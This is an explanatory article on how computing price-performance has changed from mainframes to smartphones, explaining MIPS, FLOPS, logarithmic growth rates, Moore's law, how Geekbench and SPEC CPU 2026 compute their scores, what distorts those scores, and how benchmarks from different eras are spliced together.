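# The falling price of computing power from mainframes to smartphones, and what benchmark comparisons across eras show

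## What compute per dollar means, and which machines are compared

Compute per dollar, also called price-performance, is a computer's speed divided by its inflation-adjusted price. It has risen enormously since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Many people learn of this increase through comparisons between a phone and a 1980s supercomputer. Reisinger (2016), in *Why Your iPhone Could Have Cost $32 Million in 1985*, reported an estimate that matching a high-end smartphone in 1985 would have required a Cray-2 supercomputer. A later BGR article, *How Does An '80s Supercomputer Compare To A Modern iPhone?*, compared the iPhone 17 with the same machine.

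Other comparisons start with a personal computer. *AI is killing the cheap smartphone* (Oks, 2026) uses the IBM PC AT, which cost an affluent American about $6,000 in 1985 ($19,400 in 2026 dollars) and ran about 900,000 instructions per second. It compares this with phones sold at market stalls in Nairobi or Lagos for $30 to $120, which perform billions of calculations per second. Oks concluded that the phone is thousands of times more powerful at about 0.3 percent of the price, and that falling prices spread computing power to the world's poor.

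That argument contains three claims. The first is that the phone does more work per second than the old computer. The second is that a given amount of speed costs less than it used to. The third is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population, and says that people who had no computer now own and use one because speed became cheap. Testing the speed claim requires running comparable programs on both machines. The price claim also requires prices and a way to adjust them for inflation, and the diffusion claim requires data on who owns, uses and benefits from the devices. The Cray-2 was very fast but not cheap, and a cheap machine can go unused where people have no electricity or network.

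The Next Web's *AI is killing the cheap smartphone*, a retelling of Oks's essay of the same title, misstates the speed claim by turning billions of calculations per second into a processor "billions of times faster." The PC AT ran 900,000 instructions per second, so a phone that runs one billion is about 1,100 times faster.

### The machines

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, divided computers into classes. *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (Bell, 2007) defines a class as a set of computers in one price range that share a type of software, a network and a way for people to use them.

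Mainframes came first. Companies and governments bought them for accounting, record keeping and scientific calculation, and ran them as a shared service. The earliest, such as the UNIVAC 1 of 1951, cost $1 million or more, or $8.5 million in 2007 dollars according to Bell. Large mainframes later rose to about $4 million and stayed near that price.

Minicomputers were smaller machines for a laboratory, a factory or a single department. Bell put their prices between $10,000 and $1 million. The PDP-8, which Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1965 at $18,000, often controlled instruments or industrial processes. Digital's VAX-11/780 of 1978 cost $120,000 to $160,000 and rivaled much more expensive mainframes, according to the Computer History Museum's *VAX 11/780 Computer*.

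A supercomputer is one of the fastest machines of its day and can cost tens of millions of dollars. Scientists use supercomputers to simulate very large systems, such as the climate. The US Departments of Defense and Energy both used the Cray-2, according to SlashGear's *How Do Modern iPhones Stack Up Against An '80s Supercomputer?* Buyers pay a premium for having so much speed in one machine. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) calculated that an IBM supercomputer with a list price of $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer did in 2004. The two-year gap accounts for part of that difference, but a comparison that starts from a supercomputer still starts from an unusually high price per unit of speed.

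Personal computers serve one person at a time. Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack sold them for homes and classrooms from 1977. IBM followed in 1981 with a model priced at $1,565, which Human Progress' *Vastly cheaper computation* puts at $4,535 in 2018 dollars. Engineers and designers used similar but more powerful machines called workstations. Bell's 2008 version, *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, distinguishes the two by whether a person or an organization bought the machine, with organizations buying the workstations.

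The smartphone combines a computer with a telephone, a camera and a music player. In 2008, Bell expected phone-sized devices to become the personal computer for perhaps most of the four billion people who didn't have one. The cheapest phones Oks cites cost $30, while Gadget Review's *Memory Crisis Triggers Record Smartphone Market Collapse* gives about $523 as the standard price in 2026.

### How to state a computer's speed

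A processor runs a program one instruction at a time. Each instruction is a small step, such as adding two numbers or fetching a number from memory. An internal clock sets the pace, and the clock rate is the number of ticks, or cycles, per second. One megahertz is a million cycles per second.

MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, was an early measure for comparing mainframes. In simplified form:

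MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 1,000,000)

Clock rate alone is a poor guide to a processor's speed, because designs differ in how many cycles they need per instruction. A 6-megahertz processor that averages six cycles per instruction executes 6,000,000 / 6 = 1,000,000 instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. A design that averages three cycles reaches 2 MIPS at the same clock rate.

MIPS has a weakness too, because instructions differ between processors. Nordhaus notes that some designs have 200 to 400 different instructions and others only 30 to 50. A processor with simpler instructions may need more of them to finish the same job, so a higher MIPS figure does not always mean the job finishes sooner. The most careful studies tried to correct for part of this by weighting instructions according to how often computer centers used them. By a common convention, the VAX-11/780 counts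 as a 1 MIPS machine, and many other machines have been rated against it.

FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, counts only arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.25. Supercomputer makers quote speeds in FLOPS because scientific simulation consists largely of such arithmetic. A gigaflops is a billion FLOPS. MIPS can't be converted to FLOPS at a fixed rate, because a machine can be excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at the other. A phrase like "billions of calculations per second" could refer to either.

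Modern processors also complicate the comparison because most have several cores, each of which can run a program by itself. Four cores can do up to four times the work of one, but only if the software divides the job among them. Bell judged in 2007 that desktop systems made no use of this parallelism. Supercomputers depend on it. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 280,600 gigaflops in 2006 with 131,072 processors, or about 2 gigaflops each. Nordhaus suspected that its makers had tuned it to the test, and he considered such machines less versatile than personal computers.

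A benchmark avoids some of these problems by timing whole jobs. It is a fixed set of programs that testers run on different machines to compare their speeds. One suite that Nordhaus describes includes programs for file compression, chess and fluid dynamics. Geekbench, another such benchmark, runs on both phones and personal computers.

### Dividing speed by price

With a speed and a price in hand, the ratio is simple:

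compute per dollar = speed / real price

The real price is the price adjusted for inflation. Economists adjust it with a deflator, an index of prices or wages that converts the money of different years into comparable amounts. In Oks's example, the deflator multiplies the 1985 price by about 3.2.

Compute per dollar can rise a great deal while the price of a computer stays the same. For example, a computer might cost $1,000 and have a speed of 100 units, and a new model three years later might also cost $1,000 but have a speed of 400. The price per unit of speed would have fallen 75 percent, from $10 to $2.50. If other prices rose by 5 percent over those three years, the new model's price would be about $952 in the earlier dollars, or $2.38 per unit.

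Real manufacturers behave much like this. Apple's Macintosh cost $2,495 in 1984, and Bell compared it with a $1,500 portable from 2007 that had roughly 8,000 times the memory. He explained the pattern by the total cost of ownership. If a computer costs 1 unit to buy and 3 more in software, support and other expenses, doubling its speed at the same price doubles the speed per unit of total cost. Cutting the price by a quarter at the same speed improves that figure by only 7 percent. Bell's comparison is somewhat lopsided because the price cut is modest, but even halving the price would improve the figure by just 14 percent. Customers also want to keep their old programs and data, so they have little reason to switch to a cheaper machine that does no more than their present one.

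According to Bell, a cheaper class of computer appears about once a decade, when manufacturers use improved chips to build a new minimal computer for new uses instead of a faster version of an old one. The PDP-8 and the devices that became the smartphone were examples.

Compute per dollar also depends on what the price covers. According to Nordhaus, an Intel processor cost $218 in late 2005 and the Dell computer containing it cost $809, so compute per dollar was 3.7 times higher for the chip alone than for the complete machine. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that the cost of a basic operation can be calculated for every kind of computer, but it ignores the storage and the input and output equipment that make up most of the cost of some systems. Mainframe buyers also paid for tape drives and reliability.

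Of Oks's two machines, the PC AT delivered about 46 instructions per second for each 2026 dollar. The phone, at 0.3 percent of the PC AT's price, costs about $58. If it performs one billion calculations per second, it delivers about 17 million per second per dollar, roughly 370,000 times as many as the PC AT. This figure multiplies the gain in speed by the fall in price, and it is rough because it treats a "calculation" as equal to an "instruction."

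### Growth rates and doubling times

Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Bell's list of computer prices, in a slide deck from Microsoft Research, has nine tiers, each ten times as expensive as the one below. They range from $1 chips in greeting cards to $100 million national computing centers, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. The 370,000-fold improvement is between five and six orders of magnitude.

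To compare periods of different length, researchers convert such factors into yearly rates, and they do so in two ways. The ordinary growth rate is the familiar percentage change from one year to the next. The logarithmic growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity:

logarithmic rate = ln(later value / earlier value) / number of years

Ordinary and logarithmic growth rates are nearly equal for small changes but diverge when growth is fast. A quantity that doubles every year has an ordinary growth rate of 100 percent and a logarithmic rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. Nordhaus preferred logarithmic rates because ordinary percentages make a fall look smaller than the matching rise. If compute per dollar doubles in a year, the price of a unit of speed halves. The ordinary rates are then 100 percent and −50 percent, while the logarithmic rates are 0.69 and −0.69. Economists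 often write logarithmic rates as percentages, so a "69 percent" annual logarithmic decline means that the price halves each year.

| Logarithmic rate per year | Yearly rise in compute per dollar | Yearly fall in price per unit of speed | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 10% | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| 0.15 | 16% | 14% | 4.6 years | 15 years |
| 0.35 | 42% | 30% | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
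| 0.69 | 100% | 50% | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |

The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the logarithmic growth rate, and the time for a tenfold increase is 2.3 divided by the same rate. With the second formula, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* could convert growth of around 16 percent a year into a tenfold increase in roughly 16 years.

Oks's comparison spans 41 years, and its factor of 370,000 equals a logarithmic rate of 0.31 per year, or a doubling about every 2.2 years. If the phone were three times faster than assumed, the rate would rise only to 0.34. Over four decades, a sizable error at either end has little effect on the yearly average, but the average doesn't show whether some periods were faster or slower than others.

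### Moore's law

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, though people often use the name for all of this progress. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one circuit to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but with too many, more circuits come out defective and the cost per component rises. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would be 65,000 in 1975. In 1975, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*.

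A chip's speed does not follow directly from its number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up most of a chip's components. Designers can use extra transistors for faster circuits, more memory within the chip or more cores, and a program may benefit from some of these and not others. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001 computer performance grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. He took the law to mean a doubling every 18 months, a logarithmic rate of 0.46 a year. The gap would be wider if the law were taken to mean a doubling every two years, a rate of 0.35. He also found rapid gains from the mid-1940s, well before integrated circuits existed.

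A device's price can also rise without any change in its processor. Moore forecast that the manufacturing cost per component would fall by nine-tenths between 1965 and 1970, but a buyer pays for the whole device. In 2026 memory makers were diverting production from phones to AI data centers, and The Next Web reported that memory had risen from around 15 percent of the cost of a budget Android phone's parts to as much as 50 percent. It also reported that phones that used to sell for $50 now cost $120 or more. If the processor is the same, compute per dollar has fallen by more than half.

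## How Geekbench and SPEC turn run times into a score

Compute-per-dollar figures for phones and personal computers often use a Geekbench score as the measure of speed. Primate Labs makes Geekbench. The company's founder, John Poole, created the benchmark after a new Power Mac G5 disappointed him even though other benchmarks rated it highly, according to PC Perspective's *Geekbench 6, Benchmark Just About Anything* (2023). For servers, the usual benchmark is SPEC CPU, from the nonprofit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), whose members include computer makers, software companies and universities. Both benchmarks compare a machine's run times with those of a reference machine and average the results into a composite score.

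### One run of Geekbench 6

Each test in Geekbench, called a workload, imitates an everyday task. Geekbench 6 has workloads that blur the background of a video call, remove unwanted objects from a photo and find a route on a map, according to the release text in TechSpot's *Geekbench Android*. The program runs the workloads on one core and then on all cores. By default, it pauses for two seconds between workloads to limit the effect of heat, according to XDA Developers.

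The program then compares the machine's speed on each workload with that of the reference machine, a PC with an Intel Core i7-12700 processor. Primate Labs' *Intel Core i5-12500*, a page of results for a related chip, gives the reference score as 2,500 and explains that double the score means double the performance. In terms of run times:

workload score = 2,500 × reference machine's time / tested machine's time

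A machine that compresses a set of files in half the reference time therefore scores 5,000 on that workload.

Geekbench sorts the workloads into two groups. Integer workloads, such as file compression, work mostly with whole numbers and text, while the floating-point workloads include image editing. The subscore for each group is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers:

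geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a machine scores 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 on three integer workloads. The geometric mean is 2,500, because the first score is double that and the third is half, so the two cancel out. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 2,917.

The composite score gives the integer subscore a weight of 65 percent and the floating-point subscore 35 percent:

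composite = 0.65 × integer subscore + 0.35 × floating-point subscore

With an integer subscore of 2,500 and a floating-point subscore of 3,000, the composite is 1,625 + 1,050 = 2,675. Geekbench does this calculation separately for the single-core and multi-core scores.

The weights are a judgment about what people do with their devices, and someone with different habits could reasonably choose others. Signal65's *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026), which tested four laptops with the newest version, shows how much results can differ by task. On a single core, Apple's MacBook Air scored 5,040 at playing video with live captions, against 2,899 for a laptop with an AMD processor. But the AMD laptop had the highest score of the four at photo editing, and all four were within about 10 percent of each other at compressing audio. The composite score is a fair guide for someone who does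 a bit of everything, but is less useful to someone who edits photos all day.

### Why the type of average matters

SPEC uses the geometric mean for its overall score, and this has a useful consequence. On each program, a machine's result is the reference machine's time divided by its own. If machines A and B take times a and b on a program and the reference machine takes r, their results are r/a and r/b. Dividing A's geometric mean by B's gives:

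(product of all r/a)^(1/n) / (product of all r/b)^(1/n) = (product of all b/a)^(1/n)

SPEC's choice of reference machine changes the size of the scores but not the ratio between them, because the reference times cancel when one score is divided by another. A machine that scores 20 percent higher than another would do so with any reference machine.

A weighted arithmetic mean, such as the one in the last step of Geekbench's calculation, doesn't have this property. Suppose machine A has a raw integer speed of 4 and a raw floating-point speed of 1, while machine B has speeds of 2 and 3. The table shows the results of dividing those speeds by the speeds of two possible reference machines and applying Geekbench 6's weights.

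| Reference machine (integer, floating point) | Machine A | Machine B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.95 | 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 = 2.35 | A |
| 4 and 1 | 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.375 | B |

The lead changes with the reference machine, even though the two machines being compared stay the same. If the reference machine has an integer speed of 4, every integer result is divided by 4, so a unit of raw integer speed adds 0.1625 to the composite instead of 0.65. The balance between the reference machine's speeds therefore acts as a second, hidden set of weights. A weighted geometric mean with the same 65 and 35 percent weights puts A ahead by about 7 percent in both rows.

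The problem is milder in practice. Primate Labs keeps the same reference machine throughout a version, so everyone who uses that version gets the same ranking. Most processors also differ much less in their relative strengths than A and B do. Still, a lead of a few percent in the Geekbench composite could partly reflect the choice of reference machine.

Computer scientists have disagreed about which average to use for benchmark scores since at least the 1980s. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends the geometric mean for benchmark suites because it gives the same percentage gain equal weight on every program. It is less suitable for someone who runs a fixed list of jobs one after another and cares about the total time, because a minute saved on a long job then matters as much as a minute saved on a short one, even though the percentage gains are very different.

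*Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025) compares two computers on 12 programs. The geometric means of their scores are almost identical, at 9.60 and 9.59, but the first computer finishes all the programs in 2,010 seconds and the second takes 2,166, or 8 percent longer. The slower computer has the higher arithmetic mean, 10.19 to 9.74. The faster one has the higher harmonic mean, 9.45 to 8.94, which is the number of programs divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores. The geometric mean is a sensible choice for measuring compute per dollar because the aim is a typical ratio of speeds, but it can't predict how long a particular workload will take.

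### How Geekbench has changed

Each new version of Geekbench has used a new reference machine, and some have also changed what the multi-core score measures. GizBeat lists the reference processors for versions 3 and 4.

| Version | Reference processor | Its score | Multi-core tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intel Core i5-2520M | 2,500 | A separate task for each core |
| 4 | Intel Core i7-6600U | 4,000 | A separate task for each core |
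| 5 | Intel Core i3-8100 | 1,000 | A separate task for each core |
| 6 | Intel Core i7-12700 | 2,500 | All cores share one task |
| 7 | AMD Ryzen 7 7700 | 2,500 | Several cores only where the real application uses them |

A score of 2,500 therefore stands for a different speed in versions 3, 6 and 7, and comparing machines across versions requires splicing.

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, criticized the early versions of Geekbench for combining very different tests into one score. Encryption was a particular problem because some processors have special instructions that make it many times faster but don't speed up most other programs.

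Later versions of Geekbench used larger tests and limited the role of encryption. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 4* (2016) describes workloads based on widely used software, including the SQLite database and the PDFium document viewer. According to Primate Labs' *Geekbench 5 CPU Workloads* (2019), version 5 gave encryption its own subscore, weighted at 5 percent, with integer work at 65 percent and floating-point work at 30 percent.

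Even a 5 percent weight can matter a lot in an arithmetic mean. A machine that encrypts ten times as fast as the reference but equals it on everything else would score 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.65 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 1,000 = 1,450, which is 45 percent above the reference. A weighted geometric mean would raise the score by only 12 percent. Geekbench 6 has no encryption subscore, though some larger tasks still include encryption.

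The multi-core tests changed most in version 6. Earlier versions gave each core its own task, so adding cores almost always raised the score. In version 6 the cores work together on one task, as they might when a photo editor applies a filter to a large image. Kechagias, in *How Geekbench 6 Multicore Is Broken by Design*, tested the change on rented cloud servers. Geekbench 6 ran 3.2 times faster on 4 cores than on one, 4.9 times faster on 8 and 12.1 times faster on 64. On 180 cores it ran only 10.3 times faster, whereas Geekbench 5 ran 63 times faster on the same machine. The Geekbench 6 test that processes 190 text files never ran more than about 1.35 times faster than on one core, although many of those files could presumably be processed separately.

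Kechagias objected that people run several programs at once and servers handle many users' requests at once, so a test in which all cores share one task understates what extra cores can do. This objection is strong for servers but weaker for phones, which have far fewer cores and often run one demanding app at a time.

Primate Labs went further in the same direction with Geekbench 7, released in July 2026. A workload now runs on several cores only if the application it imitates does. The multi-core suite leaves out the web browser test, for example, because browsers do most of their work on one core or a few, according to TechSpot's *Geekbench*. Version 7 also added video, audio and game-physics workloads. ServeTheHome's *Geekbench 7 is Out with a Major Overhaul* (2026) describes it as suited to phones, laptops and modest workstations, but a poor fit for servers with many cores.

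The choice between single-core and multi-core scores can reverse a ranking. In Signal65's tests with Geekbench 7, a Lenovo laptop with a 12-core Qualcomm processor trailed the MacBook Air by roughly 12 percent on one core but led it by nearly 30 percent on all cores. Compute per dollar also depends on this choice, so a figure based on Geekbench should state both the version and the score used.

### SPEC CPU 2026

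SPEC released the latest version of its processor benchmark on May 5, 2026. SPEC (2026) reports that its committee considered more than 70 applications and turned 38 of them into 52 benchmarks, nine more than in the 2017 version. The programs include a chess engine, a Python interpreter, a weather model and a neuron simulator. Some appear in two forms, one for measuring speed and one for throughput.

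The speed suites run one copy of each program and show how soon a single job finishes. The rate suites run many copies at once and show how much work a machine completes in a given time. SPEC defines a machine's result on each program as follows:

speed result = reference machine's time / tested machine's time

rate result = number of copies × reference machine's time / tested machine's time

In one of SPEC's examples, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello, and a newer machine took 2,956. The newer machine's speed result is 37,556 / 2,956, or about 12.7. In a rate example with a related program, the reference machine ran one copy in 638 seconds and another machine ran four copies in about 295. The second machine's rate result is 4 × 638 / 295, or about 8.65. Testers run each suite two or three times. With three runs, SPEC's software uses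 the median result for each program, and with two it uses the slower one. The overall score is the geometric mean of those results.

The gap between a laptop and a server can look very different on the two measures. In early results listed in Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite*, a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro processor scored 3.9 on the integer speed suite, and the best server scored 8.26, about twice as much. On the integer rate suite, the MacBook scored 82.7 and the best server 1,270, about 15 times as much. A large server has far more cores than a laptop, but each core is not dramatically faster, and many programs can't divide their work among hundreds of cores. The speed suites do use several cores where a program allows it. Nine of the 13 integer speed benchmarks now use more than one core, compared with one in the 2017 version, according to *Performance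 Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026).

SPEC supplies its programs as source code, which testers turn into instructions for a particular processor with a program called a compiler. Geekbench comes ready to run, like most consumer software, as a Chips and Cheese article reposted on bubbles.town points out. Source code lets SPEC cover new processors and compilers, and testers can check exactly what each program does, but the score also depends on the compiler and its settings. SPEC therefore publishes base scores, which use a fairly simple set of compiler options, and peak scores, for which testers can tune the programs more aggressively.

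A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, scored 3.72 base and 3.93 peak on the floating-point rate suite, according to a test report from SPEC (2026). Tuning made the suite's translation program about a third faster, but the overall score rose by less than 6 percent. Because the score is a geometric mean of 12 programs, a one-third gain on a single program raises the overall score by only about 2.4 percent.

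SPEC's code must run everywhere, which also affects the programs it can include. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SPEC CPU*, explain that the committee replaces code written for particular processors with portable equivalents. The committee considered but left out llama.cpp, which runs AI language models, and whisper.cpp, which transcribes speech, because both depend heavily on processor-specific code and no longer behaved as they do in real use without it. It also omitted the AV1 video and Opus audio formats to avoid accusations of bias, since many of its members work for chip companies.

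Geekbench 7 includes AV1, Opus and the Whisper speech-recognition model that whisper.cpp runs. SPEC CPU 2026 also contains some AI, such as a translation program and a chess engine with a neural network. But a processor with fast AI instructions may look better on Geekbench than on SPEC, because the two organizations chose different software to test.

### What can distort a score

Special instructions can change results even within a single version of a benchmark. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (jia.je, 2026) describes a test of SPEC's chess engine with and without a compiler option that allows every instruction the machine supports. The option cut the total time from 196 seconds to 105 and raised the score from 6.4 to 12. Almost all of the gain came from the parts that use a neural network, while the part that evaluates positions by older methods went from 47 seconds to 43.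 The processor was the same in both runs, so a comparison of two machines with different compiler options could be off by nearly a factor of two on this program.

Torvalds has complained about this kind of gain more generally. TechPowerUp reported that he accused Intel of "trying to create magic instructions" that would look good on benchmarks. He was writing about the company's AVX-512 instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Whether the accusation is fair depends on the software, because the benchmark should count the instructions if ordinary programs use them.

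This question came up in a 2026 dispute over an Intel tool that rewrites the instructions of certain programs to make them faster. Geekbench 6 was one of the few programs the tool supported. According to Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026), the tool raised some workload scores by up to 40 percent and overall scores by up to 8 percent. Primate Labs initially put a warning on every result from processors that could run the tool, because it could not tell which results had used it. The company later added a way to detect the tool and found that the rewritten program executed 14.6 times as many vector instructions, according to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*.

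HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* explains that Intel defended the tool on the grounds that it is off by default and doesn't change the program's output. Both points are reasonable, and the speedup is real. But Primate Labs has the better argument about the score, because the tool speeds up only Geekbench and a handful of other programs, while the score is supposed to indicate how fast the machine runs software in general.

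Memory also affects the score, as SPEC intends, so a benchmark score describes a whole machine even when a chart lists it under the name of a processor. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting, and copies that run at the same time compete for the same memory. On the Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, 20 copies produced 11 times the integer throughput of one copy but less than 8 times the floating-point throughput, according to results that Tom's Hardware listed. Some machines don't have enough memory to finish the test. Each copy in the rate suites needs 2 gigabytes, and a high-end AMD workstation with 128 gigabytes ran out, according to ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* (2026).

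The operating system has a smaller effect, at least on SPEC. Madhav and colleagues aimed for programs that spend at least 95 percent of their time running their own code rather than the operating system's. Geekbench has to run on whatever operating system a phone or computer has, and Primate Labs sometimes uses different compilers for different systems. For version 5, it used Apple's Xcode for iPhones and Macs and the Clang 8.0 compiler for Android, Windows and Linux. Xcode also includes a form of Clang, so the difference was probably modest.

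Processors slow down when they get too hot, which matters most in small devices such as phones, which have no fan. Primate Labs added pauses because workloads late in a run would otherwise score lower than early ones. The pauses make the score more consistent, but they may also make it higher than the speed a phone can sustain through an hour of heavy use. Multi-core tests produce more heat, and XDA Developers' *Geekbench 4* found that they exposed the thermal limits of phone processors. The Raspberry Pi 5 in SPEC's report was cooled with a portable desk fan, which the tester disclosed.

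Laptops may also slow down on battery power to save energy. When Signal65 unplugged its test laptops, the single-core score fell nearly 16 percent on the Intel machine and 23 percent on the AMD machine, but barely changed on the Apple and Qualcomm machines. Signal65 tested only one laptop with each processor, so some of the gap may come from the manufacturers' power settings.

Individual results that users upload are the least reliable numbers. Primate Labs' *Top Single-Core Geekbench 6 CPU Results* lists several machines with an Intel Core i7-12700, the reference processor, at 6,705 instead of about 2,500. Their multi-core scores are also exactly 6,705, which makes no sense for a 12-core processor. A later copy of the chart included a Samsung phone with a single-core score of 15,358, about six times that of the reference PC. SPEC reviews the results it publishes and requires testers to disclose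 their hardware and software, but Geekbench accepts results from anyone. For a compute-per-dollar estimate, the median of many uploads for the same model is much safer than the highest one.

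## How scores from different decades are joined into one scale

Mainframes and minicomputers from the 1980s can't run Geekbench, which Primate Labs distributes as compiled programs for current phones and computers. They can't run the SPEC CPU 2026 rate suites either, even if the source code is compiled for them, because each copy of a program needs 2 gigabytes of memory, about 8,000 times as much as the typical 1980s computer in Nordhaus's data had. Any "Geekbench score" for a machine of that era is therefore converted from another measurement.

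Researchers put scores from different decades on one scale in three ways. They run an old program on new machines, link two benchmarks through a machine that ran both, or calculate a machine's speed from its technical specifications.

### Running an old program on new machines

SPEC's first benchmark, the SPECmark of 1989, gave its reference machine, the VAX-11/780, a score of 1. John Henning, an Oracle engineer and longtime member of SPEC's processor committee, ran the same programs on a modern server. *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?* (Henning, 2021) reports an estimated score of 17,826 for one core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6354, which means that the core did the work of nearly 18,000 VAXes on these programs. Over the 43 years between the two machines, performance grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.23 a year, doubling about every three years.

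Henning called the score an estimate because he had to change the code, and SPEC had not approved the changes. He replaced the timer, resolved clashes between names and corrected data types that led to wrong answers. He ran out of time to prepare every program for 64-bit mode, so he compiled some in 32-bit mode. He also used a modern compiler, so some of the gain probably comes from three decades of compiler improvements rather than from the processor.

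The result also depends on how much of the machine the test uses. Henning ran many copies of the programs at once on the server's 36 cores, on two processor chips, and got a throughput equal to that of more than 400,000 VAXes, about 22 times the single-core figure.

Dave Plummer, a former Microsoft developer who restores old computers, made a similar comparison across 25 machines using his own version of Dhrystone, a small program from 1984 that does whole-number arithmetic and handles text. According to Tom's Hardware's *Veteran dev’s newest computer is ‘200,000 times’ faster than his oldest* (2025), a PDP-11/34 minicomputer from 1976 scored 240 and a Mac Pro from 2023 scored 47,808,764, about 199,000 times as much. That is a growth rate of 0.26 a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. An Amiga 500, a popular home computer of the 1980s, scored 1,000, and the cheap Raspberry Pi 4B scored nearly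 10 million.

The VAX-11/780 provides a common baseline for comparing the two experiments. Netlib's *Dhrystone 2.1 and 1.1 MIPS Results* lists its Dhrystone score as 1,757. If Plummer's version produces comparable numbers, one core of the Mac scores about 27,200 times as high as the VAX. Henning's figure for a different processor, two years older, was 17,826. The results are reasonably close, but both come from 1980s programs that share some weaknesses.

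### Why small old programs mislead

Dhrystone consists of about 100 statements and takes up 1 to 1.5 kilobytes. HotHardware's *From 1976 To Today, Dhrystone Benchmarks Reveal How Far CPUs Have Come* notes that it fits entirely in the cache of any processor newer than Intel's 486. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor, and a program that stays there runs without waiting for main memory.

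A test result on Geekbench (2025) shows a delay of 62 nanoseconds in reaching main memory on a PC with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700 processor, or about 310 ticks of the processor's clock at 5 gigahertz. Large modern programs often run into such delays, but Dhrystone doesn't on a modern machine, so it overstates how much faster those programs would run.

Compilers cause a different problem, because a good one deletes any calculation whose result is never used, known as "dead code." Henning describes a computer maker's 1985 performance report in which two benchmarks had a run time of zero seconds for this reason. Compilers could delete so much of the first version of Dhrystone that its creator, Reinhold Weicker, warned that relying on its numbers "can be hazardous to your professional health," according to Netlib. SPECmark checks that each program produces acceptable answers, which rules out some of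 these failures. But several of its programs read no input, so a sufficiently advanced compiler could compute the answer in advance and leave only an instruction to print it.

Other features of Dhrystone make modern machines look slower than they are. It runs on one core and uses no vector instructions such as AVX-512. Plummer's 200,000-fold figure is probably too high for a program that often waits for memory, and too low for photo editing, which can use vector instructions and several cores.

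SPEC dealt with the problem by replacing its programs with much larger ones in each new version. The newer suites test modern machines better, but their scores are on different scales.

### Splicing two benchmarks

Splicing joins two scales by means of a link machine, which has run both benchmarks:

new-scale score = old score × (link machine's new score / link machine's old score)

Suppose a link machine scores 2,000 on a modern benchmark and 17,826 on the SPECmark. The VAX has a SPECmark of 1, so its score on the modern scale would be 1 × 2,000 / 17,826, or about 0.11. Nobody could check that score by running the modern benchmark on a VAX.

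The formula assumes that the old machine's score would change by the same factor as the link machine's. Signal65 ran Geekbench 6 and Geekbench 7 on four laptops, and the results show how far off that assumption can be. The table gives the ratio of each laptop's Geekbench 7 score to its Geekbench 6 score.

| Processor | Single-core ratio | Multi-core ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 0.85 | 1.16 |
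| Apple M5 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Intel Core Ultra X9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 | 0.91 | 1.04 |

Single-core scores fell by 9 to 15 percent, while changes in multi-core scores ranged from about −2 to +16 percent. A computer with a multi-core score of 10,000 on Geekbench 6 would get 11,600 on the new scale if the Qualcomm laptop is used to link the two scales, but 9,800 if the Intel laptop is used. The first figure is 18 percent higher than the second. For single-core scores, the largest difference between links is about 7 percent.

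The ratios differ mainly because the tasks changed. Release notes on TechSpot list more varied files to compress, more documents to display and new image formats. The redesigned multi-core suite helped the Qualcomm processor most, because it has more cores than the other three. Signal65 considers differences of 2 percent to be within measurement noise.

SPEC scores from different versions of the benchmark are also hard to join into one scale. ServeTheHome ran the 2017 and 2026 versions of SPEC CPU on three machines with Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors. When the machines ran one copy of each program, their 2026 integer scores were 55 to 58 percent of their 2017 scores. For floating-point scores, the ratio ranged from 46 percent on the Nvidia machine to 54 percent on the Intel one, which is about 17 percent higher. SPEC publishes no official conversion factor, and any single factor would misstate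 the score of at least one of these machines.

Even a small update to a benchmark can make its new scores not directly comparable with old ones. Geekbench 6.1 raised single-core scores by up to 5 percent and multi-core scores by up to 10 percent over version 6.0, according to release notes on TechSpot. But Primate Labs describes processor scores from Geekbench 7.0 and 7.1 as fully comparable.

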